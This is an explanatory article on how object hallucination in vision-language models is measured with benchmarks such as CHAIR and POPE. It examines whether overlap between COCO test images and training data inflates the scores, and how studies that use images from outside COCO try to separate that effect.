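# Object-hallucination benchmarks built on images from outside COCO

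## How object hallucination is measured and why researchers look beyond COCO images

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as a caption for a photograph, an answer to a question about it or a response to an instruction that refers to it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a visual encoder turns the image into vectors and a connecting mechanism lets a language model use them to write the answer. Object hallucination occurs when the model's output wrongly states that an object is in the image.

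Researchers have measured object hallucination mostly on one collection of photographs, COCO (Common Objects in Context). Many of the models they test were also trained on COCO, so their scores may be better than they would be on unfamiliar pictures. Some researchers have therefore rebuilt the tests with pictures from elsewhere. If a model hallucinates more on the new pictures, the difference doesn't necessarily show how much its COCO score was inflated, because it can also depend on how the tests count errors and what else changed along with the pictures.

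*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes a photograph of a woman talking on a cell phone. One captioning system, Neural Baby Talk, described her as sitting on a bench, though there is no bench in the picture. Another, TopDown, mentioned only the woman and the phone. The caption with the bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption matches those people wrote for the same picture, while the correct caption scored 0.54. A caption could resemble human captions quite well and still contain an invented object, so hallucination needed its own measure.

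### The free-description test

A free-description test has a model describe an image, then checks every object named in the description. The original is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues built for COCO. CHAIR needs an object list, a fixed set of categories that the benchmark can score, because a program cannot otherwise tell which words in a caption name objects. COCO's list has 80 categories.

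The program splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and maps synonyms to categories, so that "player" counts as a person. It handles two-word names separately, so that "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog. It then compares the categories in the caption with those in the picture, which it takes from both the labels of COCO's annotators and the objects people named in their own captions of the image. Each source fills gaps in the other. COCO's annotators labelled dining tables but not coffee tables, though people call both "tables", and people who write captions leave out many objects in the scene. When Rohrbach and colleagues used only one of the two sources, the hallucination rates they got were too high.

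CHAIR yields two numbers:

- per-mention rate = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned
- per-caption rate = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

Suppose a model writes, "A man sits at a dining table with a laptop, a cup and a cat." The program finds five objects (person, dining table, laptop, cup, cat). The records for the image contain a person, a dining table, a laptop, a cat and a chair, but no cup, so the per-mention rate is 1/5, or 20%, and the caption counts as hallucinated. If a second caption reads "A dog runs across a field with a frisbee", and the dog and the frisbee are both in the picture, the per-mention rate over the two captions is 1/7, or about 14%, and the per-caption rate is 1/2. Omitting the chair does not raise either rate. Inventing a field would not raise them either, because "field" is not on the program's list of objects.

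Both numbers are measured rates, meaning the share of mentions or captions that count as hallucinated under the benchmark's labels. The true rate is the share that would count as hallucinated if the labels were complete and correct. If there is a cup behind the laptop but everyone who labelled or captioned the image missed it, the first caption's measured per-mention rate is still 20%, while its true rate is zero.

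The measured rate also depends on the prompt. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran CHAIR on vision-language models with two prompts. When asked for "a short caption", the open model LLaVA hallucinated objects in 32.7% of captions. When asked for "a brief description", it did so in 62.7%, and the per-mention rate rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. The second prompt produced captions that were about 40% longer on average. Longer captions raise the per-caption rate in particular, since each additional object mentioned is another chance for error. InstructBLIP, which answered both prompts with very short captions, hallucinated in fewer than 4% of them. For comparison, the captioning systems tested in 2018 hallucinated in between 7.4% and 17.7% of their captions on a standard COCO test split.

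Word matching also adds noise. Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that CHAIR counts "toilet seat" as a chair; their free-description test, *THRONE*, uses language models instead of word matching. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, dropped objects such as "orange" from their main results because the word often meant the colour. The denominator also varies between studies. *RLHF-V* (2023) divides by the responses that name at least one COCO object, whereas CHAIR divides by all captions. Two published per-caption rates may therefore differ even when the images are the same.

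### The yes/no test

A yes/no test asks "Is there a [object] in the image?" about objects that are present and objects that are absent. Li and colleagues introduced the most common one, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), partly to escape CHAIR's sensitivity to prompts. They drew 500 images from COCO's validation set and wrote six questions for each, three about present objects and three about absent ones. The absent objects come from one of three procedures:

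- Random: any category on the object list that the image lacks.
- Popular: the categories that are most frequent in the whole dataset and that the image lacks.
- Adversarial: the categories that most often appear together with the objects in the image, and that the image lacks.

For the picture of the man at the table with his laptop, the random procedure might produce a question about a giraffe, the popular one about a car and the adversarial one about a keyboard. The procedures were chosen based on the models' errors in the CHAIR experiments. Roughly half of the hallucinated objects in an image belonged to the ten most frequent COCO categories, and in pictures with a dining table, more than half belonged to the ten categories that most often appear with one.

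Each procedure produces a variant with 3,000 questions. *RePOPE* (2025), a study of errors in POPE's labels, points out that the three variants use the same images and the same questions about present objects. They differ only in their questions about absent objects.

A small invented example shows how the scores work. A model answers 100 questions:

| | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|
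| Model answers "yes" | 45 | 20 |
| Model answers "no" | 5 | 30 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, (45 + 30)/100 = 75%. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are correct, 45/65 = 69%. Recall is the share of present objects to which the model answers "yes", 45/50 = 90%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 78% here. The hallucination rate in a yes/no test is a separate measure, the share of questions about absent objects that the model answers with "yes", 20/50 = 40%.

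F1 can mislead, because a model that answers "yes" to everything gets 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 66.7%. MultiModal-GPT, one of the models in the original study, did this. LLaVA said "yes" to 95% of the questions in the random variant and had an F1 of 68.65. This bias also weakens one argument for POPE, that its scores depend little on how the question is worded. Li and colleagues tried four wordings on LLaVA and found that F1 had a standard deviation of 0.78 points, against 3.22 for CHAIR's per-mention rate over four prompts, but a model that says "yes" almost regardless of the question will score about the same under any wording.

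InstructBLIP gave more balanced answers, but how often it wrongly said "yes" depended heavily on which absent objects it was asked about. The published accuracy and recall imply that, on the same photographs, it said "yes" to about 16% of absent objects in the random variant, 31% in the popular one and 45% in the adversarial one.

A model's result on one kind of test is a poor guide to its result on the other. When Kaul and colleagues ranked 11 models by their own free-description test and by POPE, both using COCO images, the rank correlation was only 0.2.

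### Why COCO became the default

Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, wanted everyday scenes in which objects appear among other objects, partly hidden or off to one side. They searched Flickr, where amateurs upload photographs, for pairs such as "dog + car", because a search for "dog" alone tends to return a large dog in the centre of the frame. They collected 328,000 images, with an average of 3.5 object categories and 7.7 individual objects in each. They chose 91 categories that a four-year-old would recognise and released 80 of them in 2014, leaving out hats, shoes, doors and mirrors, among others. They published labels for the training and validation images but not the test images, so outsiders who need labels for a benchmark have to use the training or validation sets.

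The labelling procedure matters most for hallucination tests. Asking a worker 91 separate questions about every image would have been too expensive, so Lin and colleagues sorted the categories into 11 groups. A worker first said whether the image contained anything from a group, such as animals, and then marked which ones. Eight workers labelled each image. A category counted as present if any of them marked it, and later stages removed the false alarms. Lin and colleagues reason that if each worker has at least an even chance of marking an object, the chance that all eight miss it is at most 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. From the way coverage grew as they added workers, they estimate that the procedure caught over 99% of the categories present. At 3.5 categories per image, a miss rate of 1% would leave about one image in thirty missing a label.

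Labels are exhaustive when they record every category on the object list that appears in each image. COCO's labels are estimated to be nearly exhaustive, and both CHAIR and POPE depend on this. Neither test uses verified absence, a label in which a person has confirmed that an object is not in the image. POPE treats an object as absent if it has no label, and CHAIR does so if it has neither a label nor a mention in the human captions.

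Kaul and colleagues give three reasons for using COCO in their benchmark. First, its image-level labels are exhaustive, with a recall of about 99%, for which they cite the COCO paper. Second, many vision-language models have trained partly on COCO and so should know its categories. Third, its scenes are complex enough to draw out long descriptions.

Researchers also keep using COCO out of habit. Chen and colleagues took 5,000 COCO validation images "following prior work" and used a second dataset, Objects365, as a check. *HaloProbe* (2026), a method for detecting and reducing hallucinations, applies CHAIR to COCO validation images even for recent models such as Qwen3-VL. *ESC* (2026) and *Beyond Logits* (2026), which propose ways to reduce hallucination, still report POPE scores.

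### The argument for other images

The models' familiarity with COCO, the second reason for using it, is also the main complaint against it. Li and colleagues observe that most of the instruction data for the models they studied is based on COCO. LLaVA's developers, for instance, gave COCO annotations to GPT-4 and had it write the training conversations. Overlap means that a model's training data includes the test images, or other images or labels from the same dataset.

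This concern predates these models. Rohrbach and colleagues also tested captioning systems on a rearranged version of COCO in which the pairs of objects in the test captions never occurred together in the training captions. TopDown's per-caption hallucination rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3%. Neural Baby Talk's fell from 7.4% to 6.2%, which the researchers attributed partly to its object detector having seen images from the new test split during training. The comparison kept COCO's categories and labelling but changed the test images, so it does not isolate the effect of training.

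Later work carried the worry over to whole datasets. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) took the 96 images of its benchmark from the validation and test sets of OpenImages, another photo collection, to avoid pictures that models had seen in training. *ODE* (2024) argues that fixed benchmarks invite contamination and that test data should be new to the model. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) reports that LLaVA and some other models hallucinate more on out-of-domain images than on in-domain ones, and suggests as a possible cause the many in-domain images in LLaVA's instruction tuning. That is an inference from a higher rate to an effect of training. Spelled out in full, it has four premises:

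1. The models have trained on COCO, on the test images themselves or on other images or labels from the dataset.
2. This overlap lowers their measured rate on COCO.
3. The new image source is free of overlap.
4. Nothing else that affects the measured rate differs between the two tests.

The rise in the measured hallucination rate from COCO to the new image source shows how much COCO scores overstate the models' performance.

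Say a model's per-mention rate is 20% on COCO and 30% on the new images. The argument assigns all ten points to overlap. In general the rise could have several parts:

rise in measured rate = effect of removing overlap + effect of missing labels + effect of a longer object list + effect of different pictures

Changing the prompt, or how a yes/no test picks its absent objects, would add more terms. Premises 1 and 2 make the overlap term positive, and premise 3 ensures that this term captures the whole effect of overlap. Premise 4 sets every other term to zero.

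## What counts as overlap between test images and training data

Premise 1 is that models have trained on COCO, and premise 3 is that they have not trained on whatever replaces it. Whether either is true depends on what counts as overlap. If a model trains on a COCO photograph together with a list of its objects, its training data contains the answers to POPE's questions about that photograph. Training on other COCO photographs doesn't provide those answers, but the model may still learn which objects COCO pictures tend to contain.

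### Four degrees of overlap

In labelled-image overlap, the training data contains the test image together with its object labels or text derived from them. Kaul and colleagues produced training data of this kind when they tried to make LLaVA hallucinate less. They put a list of objects before each of LLaVA's own training examples, giving each present object's rough position on a three-by-three grid and marking other objects as absent. They took the present objects from COCO's labels and favoured absent ones that often appear alongside them, much as POPE's adversarial variant does. If a POPE image were in that training set, the model would have been trained on the answers to some of POPE's questions about it.

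In unlabelled-image overlap, the training data contains a test image but not the benchmark's labels for it. COCO's photographs came from Flickr, and a copy of COCO's caption data on Hugging Face still lists each one's Flickr address. A web crawl could have collected one of these photographs from Flickr under whatever title the photographer gave it. A developer who used that crawl would then have trained on a COCO image without downloading COCO.

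Same-dataset overlap means that the training data contains images from the same dataset as the test images, but not the test images themselves. Kaul and colleagues test models on the 5,000 images in COCO's 2017 validation set. The 2017 training set contains none of those images, but it has 118,287 others from the same collection, labelled with the same 80 categories. Li and colleagues suspect that training on such images is enough to shape a model's errors, because instruction data built on COCO inherits its uneven mix of objects.

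Same-source overlap, the weakest degree, occurs when the training data contains pictures of the same kind as the test images but from another dataset, such as other people's Flickr photographs. Strictly speaking, this isn't overlap, since it need not involve any image or label from the test dataset, but two collections that draw on Flickr can include the same photograph. *RELAY* (2026), which presents a method for training compatible encoders, uses COCO and a second set of captioned Flickr photographs, and removes every training image that matches a held-out image in either dataset. Setting aside 5,000 of COCO's 118,287 training images for development should have left 113,287, but *RELAY* reports 113,280, which implies that the check removed seven more. Seven images would hardly change a benchmark score, but the check could find only exact copies and matching photo numbers, so the real number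 may be higher.

### Which models have trained on COCO images

Same-dataset overlap is well documented for the vision-language models of 2023 and 2024. Kaul and colleagues write that many models train on COCO "directly or indirectly". LLaVA-1.5 added standard question-answering datasets to LLaVA's COCO-based conversations, including VQAv2, whose questions are about COCO photographs. RefCOCO, which pairs phrases with the objects they pick out, also uses COCO photographs, as does A-OKVQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. A model can therefore be trained on all four datasets and see only COCO images.

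Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) follow the same practice in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*. They trained small Qwen3.5 models on questions from a pool of five sources, including A-OKVQA, whose images come from COCO, and they list POPE among their benchmarks. Their training set has only 2,365 pairs of images, so it contains little COCO material, but a reader who searched their description of the pool only for the word "COCO" would miss it.

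Premise 1 therefore holds if "overlap" means that the test images and training data come from the same dataset. The models may also have been trained on the test images, depending on which release of COCO their developers used.

### The 2014 and 2017 splits

POPE takes its images from COCO's 2014 validation set. Lin and colleagues' 2014 release has 82,783 training images and 40,504 validation images, while the 2017 release has 118,287 training images and 5,000 validation images. Both releases total 123,287 images. According to Voxel51's documentation page *coco 2017*, they divide the same images differently.

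It follows that most of the 2014 validation set moved into the 2017 training set. Only 5,000 images are in the 2017 validation set, so even if every one of them came from the 2014 validation set, the rest of that set must now be training data:

(40,504 − 5,000) ÷ 40,504 = 87.7%

POPE's 500 images were randomly selected from the 2014 validation images that have at least three labelled objects. If the 2017 training set includes the same proportion of these 500 as of the 2014 validation images overall, it contains about 438 of them, give or take about fifteen. A model trained on that whole set would have been trained on nearly nine in ten of POPE's images. If its developers also used the labels, the overlap includes both the images and their labels.

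Many developers seem to use the 2017 training set. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) describes it as widely used for both pretraining and instruction tuning, and therefore takes 500 images from it to study how training data influences hallucination.

LLaVA's case is less clear. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes LLaVA's instruction data as based on images from COCO 2014, but that release includes the validation images as well as the training images. If LLaVA's developers used only the 2014 training images, POPE tests LLaVA on new images from the same dataset. If they used the 2017 training set, many of POPE's images may have been in LLaVA's training data.

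Bai and colleagues also show how a check for overlap can be correct but too narrow. They ran CHAIR on 5,000 images from COCO's 2014 training set and made sure that none was among the 5,000 examples they had used to fine-tune their models. But those examples came from LLaVA's instruction data, and one of the two models, LLaVA-1.5, had trained on that data before they fine-tuned it. Their check didn't cover that earlier training. They adopted this choice of test images from a previous study, so the problem isn't confined to one paper.

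### POPE on A-OKVQA and GQA

Researchers often report POPE scores on COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA. *SDCD* (Xia, Wang and Li, 2026) does so for a method of reducing hallucination. *Mask What Matters* (2026), which proposes another such method, gives the total as 27,000 questions. Similar scores on all three datasets look like evidence that a result holds beyond COCO.

The three-dataset version of POPE uses COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA. A-OKVQA's images all come from COCO, and GQA's come from Visual Genome, a collection of densely labelled photographs drawn partly from COCO. The A-OKVQA and GQA tests are therefore weaker evidence of how a model performs outside COCO than they look.

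The labels differ more than the pictures do. For A-OKVQA and GQA, Li and colleagues had no human labels of the kind that COCO provides, so they used SEEM, a program that divides an image into regions and names what is in them. They also ran SEEM on COCO images, which makes it possible to compare the three sources with the labelling method held fixed. The F1 scores in the random variant were:

| Model | COCO, human labels | COCO, SEEM labels | A-OKVQA, SEEM labels | GQA, SEEM labels |
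|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 89.3 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 85.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 78.9 | 71.1 | 72.5 | 67.1 |
| LLaVA | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.6 | 66.6 |

(For InstructBLIP on COCO with SEEM labels, the paper prints 89.29, but the precision and recall beside it give 87.8, so the table uses that.)

LLaVA answered "yes" to about 99% of the SEEM-based questions on COCO, so its results are of little use for this comparison. The other two models' F1 scores change by −0.6 and +1.4 points from COCO to A-OKVQA, about as expected if the photographs come from the same collection. InstructBLIP's training data also included A-OKVQA, and Li and colleagues advise caution about its result there.

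Both models score lower on GQA than on COCO with SEEM labels, by about 2.5 and 4 points. Less overlap with the training data could explain the drop, but so could harder scenes in GQA or less accurate SEEM labels, equally well. Scoring GQA's COCO images separately from its other images would be more informative, since SEEM labelled both.

Replacing the labels had a larger effect than replacing the images. In the popular variant on COCO, InstructBLIP answered "yes" for 31% of absent objects under human labels, and the figures that Li and colleagues report imply 54% under SEEM labels. The choice of questions may explain part of the increase, because SEEM's labels also determined which objects counted as popular. Either way, comparing human-labelled COCO with SEEM-labelled A-OKVQA will show a gap that has nothing to do with training. *Mask What Matters* adds another difference by using RePOPE's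 corrected labels for the COCO part only.

If the new images also overlap with training data, premise 3 fails. The comparison then removes only some of the overlap, so it underestimates how much of the rise comes from overlap. Equal scores on COCO and A-OKVQA are therefore no evidence that COCO scores are free of inflation.

### Sources with other pictures

LVIS is a new set of labels for COCO's photographs, though it is sometimes grouped with the alternatives to COCO because its object list is much longer. The Hugging Face set-up instructions for Detic, an object detector, include downloading both LVIS's label files and COCO's 2017 images. LVIS can help to show how a longer object list affects a score, but not how unfamiliar images affect it.

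Kaul and colleagues chose Objects365, a separate collection, because the 11 models they tested had not been trained on it. They make a weaker claim about models in general, that training "rarely" includes it. Neither statement covers the Qwen-VL, InternVL, PaliGemma or Gemma families. Objects365 has boxes drawn around its objects, which makes it well suited to training models to locate things, so researchers need to check a newer model's list of training data before testing the model on it.

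Even for the 11 models, the statement may not cover every component. InstructBLIP, for example, uses an image encoder that other researchers had already trained with a method called EVA, so a list of InstructBLIP's training data might not include the images used to train that encoder.

Training data can also include Objects365 images under another dataset's name. *COCONut* (2024) relabels and enlarges COCO. Its largest training set has 358,000 images, of which about 116,000 come from Objects365, all containing at least one COCO category. A model trained on this training set has same-dataset overlap with an Objects365 test, even if its developers describe the data as an improved COCO. *COCONut* also labels COCO images that had no labels, so images that could previously cause only unlabelled-image overlap can now cause labelled-image overlap.

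OpenImages pictures can also enter training data through TextVQA, a set of questions about writing that appears in photographs. A model trained on TextVQA has seen some OpenImages pictures, but not necessarily their object labels or the pictures used in a given benchmark. The same concern applies to nocaps, a captioning benchmark whose pictures come from OpenImages.

AMBER takes its images from several sources, and DASH retrieves its images from a large web index. A model may therefore have seen these images during training, even though they are outside COCO.

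| Image source | Relation to COCO | How its pictures can enter training | Does premise 3 hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | Same photographs | COCO itself, or A-OKVQA's own questions | No, for models trained on COCO |
| LVIS | Same photographs, new labels | COCO itself | No, for models trained on COCO |
| GQA | Partly the same photographs | COCO, Visual Genome or GQA | At most for the part that is not from COCO |
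| Objects365 | Separate collection | Object-location training, COCONut | For the 11 models of Kaul and colleagues, encoders aside; unsettled for later families |
| OpenImages and nocaps | Separate collection | TextVQA, object-location training | Only for models whose training data excludes all of these |
| Photographs from the web | Depends on the benchmark | Web crawls | Certain only for photographs newer than the model |

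### What outsiders can and cannot check

When a developer publishes a list of training datasets, outsiders can usually establish same-dataset overlap, but they often can't tell which images or labels the developer used. "COCO" may mean either release, and the developer may have kept only some of a dataset's images. Sometimes another model writes the training text from existing labels, as GPT-4 did for LLaVA, and the resulting text may not mention those labels.

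If the developer publishes neither a list of its training sources nor the data itself, outsiders can be sure that a test photograph was not in the training data only if it was taken after the model's release. For older photographs, they have to take the developer's word or guess.

Where the training images are available, researchers can search them for copies of the test images. *RELAY* compared Flickr photo numbers and file hashes, which are short codes that match, for practical purposes, only if two files are identical byte for byte. Saving a photograph again at a smaller size changes its hash, so a resized copy that has also lost its Flickr number will escape both checks. *RELAY* acknowledges that this is not near-duplicate filtering, and that its encoders may have seen the public images in earlier training.

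Near-duplicate search compares pictures by appearance, so it can find resized, cropped or compressed copies. The researcher has to decide how similar two pictures must be to count as a match. A strict threshold misses altered copies, and a loose one matches different photographs of the same street. A match shows that the picture was in the training data, but not whether its object labels were there too. Finding no matches is informative only about the data searched, and it doesn't rule out same-dataset overlap, which by definition involves different pictures.

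When Lin and colleagues created COCO's original splits, they removed near-duplicates that fell in different splits and grouped images by photographer and date, presumably to keep shots from one outing together. The 2017 release then moved at least 35,504 validation images into the training set. Unless the new split kept those groups intact, a photograph in today's validation set may have been taken by the same person on the same day as one in the training set.

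## Whether training on an image changes how much a model hallucinates about it

Premise 2 is that training on COCO images lowers a model's measured hallucination rate on COCO. To test this, researchers need to change a model's exposure to a set of images while keeping their content the same. That is hard with a finished model because images can't be removed from its training. Researchers have instead compared images that a model has probably seen with images that it probably hasn't, and the two main attempts suggest opposite conclusions.

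### COCO photographs and recent internet photographs

*ODE* (CVPR 2025) tested MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP with yes/no questions about three sets of images: some of POPE's COCO photographs, recent photographs from the internet, and images generated for the test with Stable Diffusion 1.5. All three sets were meant to have the same "semantic distribution", roughly the same mix of subjects. Both models scored highest on the COCO photographs, and only slightly higher on the internet photographs than on the generated images.

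The researchers take this as a sign that training overlap inflates COCO scores. Using recent photographs strengthens the comparison, because they are much less likely than old ones to be in the training data of a model from 2023. The similar scores on internet and generated images also fit this interpretation, since both sets were new to the models.

It's hard to say how large the effect is, though, because the results appear as bar charts of accuracy and F1 without printed values. Both measures also mix errors about present objects with errors about absent ones, so the charts don't show whether the models said "yes" to more absent objects on the new pictures, which is what premise 2 is about.

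The larger problem is that the images being compared can differ in content. *ODE* concedes in its supplement that the internet and generated images don't match exactly in meaning, and that some discrepancy is expected from differences in specific concepts. Even two photographs of a dog with a frisbee can differ in how large the dog is and how much else they show. The supplement also plots image features, which are numbers that summarise what an image looks like. The "contaminated" images form their own cluster, while generated images fall close to uncontaminated photographs. *ODE* uses the plot to defend generated images as a substitute for real ones. But if the contaminated images are the COCO photographs, the plot also suggests that they differ in content or appearance from the pictures they were compared with.

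Such differences can greatly affect scores. LLaVA-1.5's F1 was 47.4 on images from one generator and 92.6 on images from another, although both sets were new to the model. *ODE*'s result is what we would expect if premise 2 were true, but differences between the pictures could also have produced it.

### Training images with one object covered

The POPEv2 benchmark, from *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, takes the opposite approach by altering images drawn only from COCO's training set. Some of its researchers also developed POPE.

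They drew 500 random images from the 2017 training set and chose one object in each that covered 5% to 25% of the image. If several objects qualified, they took the one whose category they had chosen least often so far. They covered the object's bounding box with a black patch, and human annotators checked that the object was no longer visible. The model gets the same question about both versions, such as "Is there a laptop in the image?" The right answer is "yes" for the original and "no" for the altered copy. In one image of a woman and a girl looking at a laptop, LLaVA-1.5, InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL all still reported a laptop after it was blacked out.

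The measured rate in this table is the share of covered objects to which the model answers "yes":

| Model | "Yes" when the object is visible | "No" when it is covered | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% | 49.0% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 94.4% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| InternVL2-26B | 87.0% | 65.2% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
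| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% | 77.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% | 64.2% | 35.8% |

The researchers conclude that models "hallucinate more frequently on images seen during training". The scores can't support that comparison, because every image in the benchmark comes from the training set. They show that models often report an object that someone has covered up, but models may do so just as often on images they have never seen.

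A model could get these answers wrong without remembering the picture in at least two ways. It could guess the object from the patch, which has the shape of the object's bounding box and so is tall and narrow for a standing person and wide for a couch. A black rectangle on a desk also looks rather like a switched-off screen. The model could also guess from the visible context. Two people leaning towards something on a table make a laptop plausible, and a person who saw the altered picture might guess the same.

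All the models saw the same patches, and Qwen2-VL-2B rarely hallucinated on them, so the patch alone isn't enough to cause the error. It is unclear why Qwen2-VL-72B did so much worse. A larger model may infer more from context, or it may remember more of its training images, and the scores fit both explanations. The researchers also found that LLaVA-1.5's internal states indicate the absence of a covered dog more reliably than its answers do, which makes it less likely that the patch looks like a dog to the model.

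Some of the errors come from a general readiness to say "yes". The researchers fine-tuned the output layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B to make it less likely to repeat hallucinated phrases from its own captions of training images. After this, the model answered "no" for 84.2% of covered objects, up from 49.0%. But the published scores imply that it recognised only 82.0% of visible objects, down from 95.4%. The model had become more cautious in general, although it had still trained on the same pictures.

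Two more controls would help separate these causes. Researchers could put a patch of the same size over empty background and ask about an object that was never there, to measure how often a patch alone prompts a "yes". They could also fill the hole with realistic background, which would remove the outline and leave only the context.

### Seen and unseen images with the same patches

The most direct evidence on premise 2 is a short experiment in the supplement to *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*. The experiment applied the same masking procedure to images from COCO's 2017 validation set and tested LLaVA-1.5 on them. The model scored a higher F1 on these images than on the training images.

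This comparison controls for much more than *ODE*'s does, because both sets of pictures come from COCO and have the same 80 categories, labelling and kind of patch. Patch shapes and visible context can explain why LLaVA-1.5 makes so many errors on both sets, but they shouldn't explain a difference between the sets unless the pictures happen to differ. If the difference is real, training on a picture made the model worse at this task, which is the reverse of what premise 2 predicts.

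There are reasons not to lean on it too heavily:

- The result is for one model and appears only as a chart. If the new set also had 500 covered objects and the model denied about half of them, a gap of up to six points in its denial rate could easily be chance.
- F1 doesn't show whether the model denied more covered objects or recognised more visible ones.
- "Seen" means that an image is in COCO's 2017 training set, which LLaVA's developers may not have used. If they used only the 2014 training set, at least 30% of the 2017 training images would be missing from that data. Other datasets in LLaVA-1.5's training mix could include some of these, as well as some of the supposedly unseen validation images.

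Mistakes about which images the model had seen would usually shrink a difference between the sets, so they are unlikely to explain the reversed result. But they make the size of the difference hard to interpret.

The supplement also reports a test on unaltered pictures. The researchers took captioning examples from LLaVA-1.5's training data, had the model describe the same images, and scored both sets of captions with CHAIR. The training captions contained almost no hallucinated objects, but the model's captions contained many. So a model can still hallucinate about a picture after training on it with an accurate description. The test had no matching set of unseen pictures, so it can't show whether the training reduced the rate of hallucination.

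In *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) built the ROPE benchmark partly to test whether training on images reduces hallucination. The model is given an image with five objects in marked boxes and picks a name for each from a list of 50. The images come from COCO and ADE20K, another labelled collection, and count as seen or unseen according to each dataset's own split. Even on seen images, the largest LLaVA model they tested named only 40% of the objects correctly when naming five at once in a mixed selection. ROPE measures a different error from POPE, because every box contains an object and the error is misnaming it.

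Researchers can easily misjudge whether a model has seen an image in training. Chen, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their split between seen and unseen images may not be strict. Their overview of earlier benchmarks lists POPE's images as unseen during instruction tuning, but most of them are probably in COCO's 2017 training set.

### New photographs with a familiar object list

Another way to change exposure is to use new photographs but ask only about categories that COCO already covers. In *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a set that could be used this way from Pascal VOC 2012, an older object-recognition dataset whose 20 categories all have counterparts among COCO's 80. They asked about one present object and three absent ones for each image, for a total of 9,000 questions about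 2,250 images. If the measured hallucination rate were higher on this set than on COCO, a longer object list couldn't be the reason, because VOC has fewer categories.

Wen and colleagues tested a detector, a small program that uses a model's internal signals to predict whether an answer is hallucinated. Their published results show how well the detector did, but not how often the models hallucinated. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the detector's AUROC was 81.4% on POPE and 94.9% on Pascal VOC. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL-2.5-4B, it was about ten points higher on Pascal VOC than on POPE. Hallucinations were therefore easier to detect on Pascal VOC, but a model could hallucinate rarely or often and still give the same AUROC.

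The answers that the detector was tested on would be enough to calculate the missing rates. A fair comparison would use the share of absent objects for which each model answers "yes", because accuracy depends on the mix of questions. A model that always answers "no" gets 75% on this Pascal VOC set and 50% on POPE. The comparison would also have to limit POPE to the same 20 categories and choose absent objects in the same way. Pascal VOC has been public for more than a decade, so someone would need to check that the tested models hadn't trained on it.

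### How familiarity could both help and hurt

*ODE*'s result and the POPEv2 supplement may both be right. Training on a photograph that contains a laptop, for example, may make a model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether the laptop is there. That answer is correct if the photograph is unaltered, but it is a hallucination if someone has covered the laptop.

This would also mean that a COCO score can be inflated without the hallucination rate being too low. Take an invented test with 50 questions about present objects and 50 about absent ones:

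| | Unfamiliar pictures | Familiar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to present objects | 40 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| "Yes" to absent objects | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 86% |
| F1 | 80% | 87% |
| Measured rate | 20% | 20% |

Here the model has higher accuracy and F1 on images it was trained on because it misses fewer objects, but its measured hallucination rate stays at 20%. Someone who saw only accuracy and F1 would conclude that the model hallucinates less on those images.

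Familiarity has a less obvious effect on answers about ordinary absent objects, the kind POPE asks about. A model trained on a full description of a desk image may have learned that the desk had no keyboard. But a model trained on thousands of other COCO desks may have learned that laptops and keyboards often appear together, and so may say "yes" when asked about a keyboard. The first effect comes from labelled-image overlap and lowers the measured hallucination rate, while the second comes from same-dataset overlap and raises it. POPEv2's seen and unseen images both come from COCO, so comparing them can't reveal the second effect, but *ODE*'s comparison could include both.

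### An experiment that would settle it

The cleanest test would train the same model twice. Researchers would randomly divide a set of labelled COCO images into halves, A and B, keeping near-duplicates and photographs from the same outing together. They would train one copy of the model with half A and the other with half B, and keep everything else the same. Then they would test both copies on both halves. If h(A on B) is the measured rate of the copy trained with A when tested on the images in B, then:

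effect of training on the test images = ½ × [h(B on A) − h(A on A) + h(A on B) − h(B on B)]

A positive result would mean that training on the images lowers the measured hallucination rate, as premise 2 claims. Any difference in difficulty between the two halves cancels out, as does any general difference in quality between the two copies of the model. A third copy, trained on similar material from outside COCO, would show the effect of same-dataset overlap. All the copies would need an image encoder that hadn't already been trained on COCO. Testing them on both unaltered and masked pictures would show whether familiarity helps in one case and hurts in the other.

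No published study appears to have measured object hallucination by training vision-language models on separate sets of images, but researchers have used this design on image encoders. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023) trained two encoders on separate parts of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They then cropped a training image so that only background remained, such as a patch of water, and found the pictures in a third part of ImageNet that the encoder placed closest to the crop. If those pictures mostly showed black swans, they guessed that the original image had contained a black swan.

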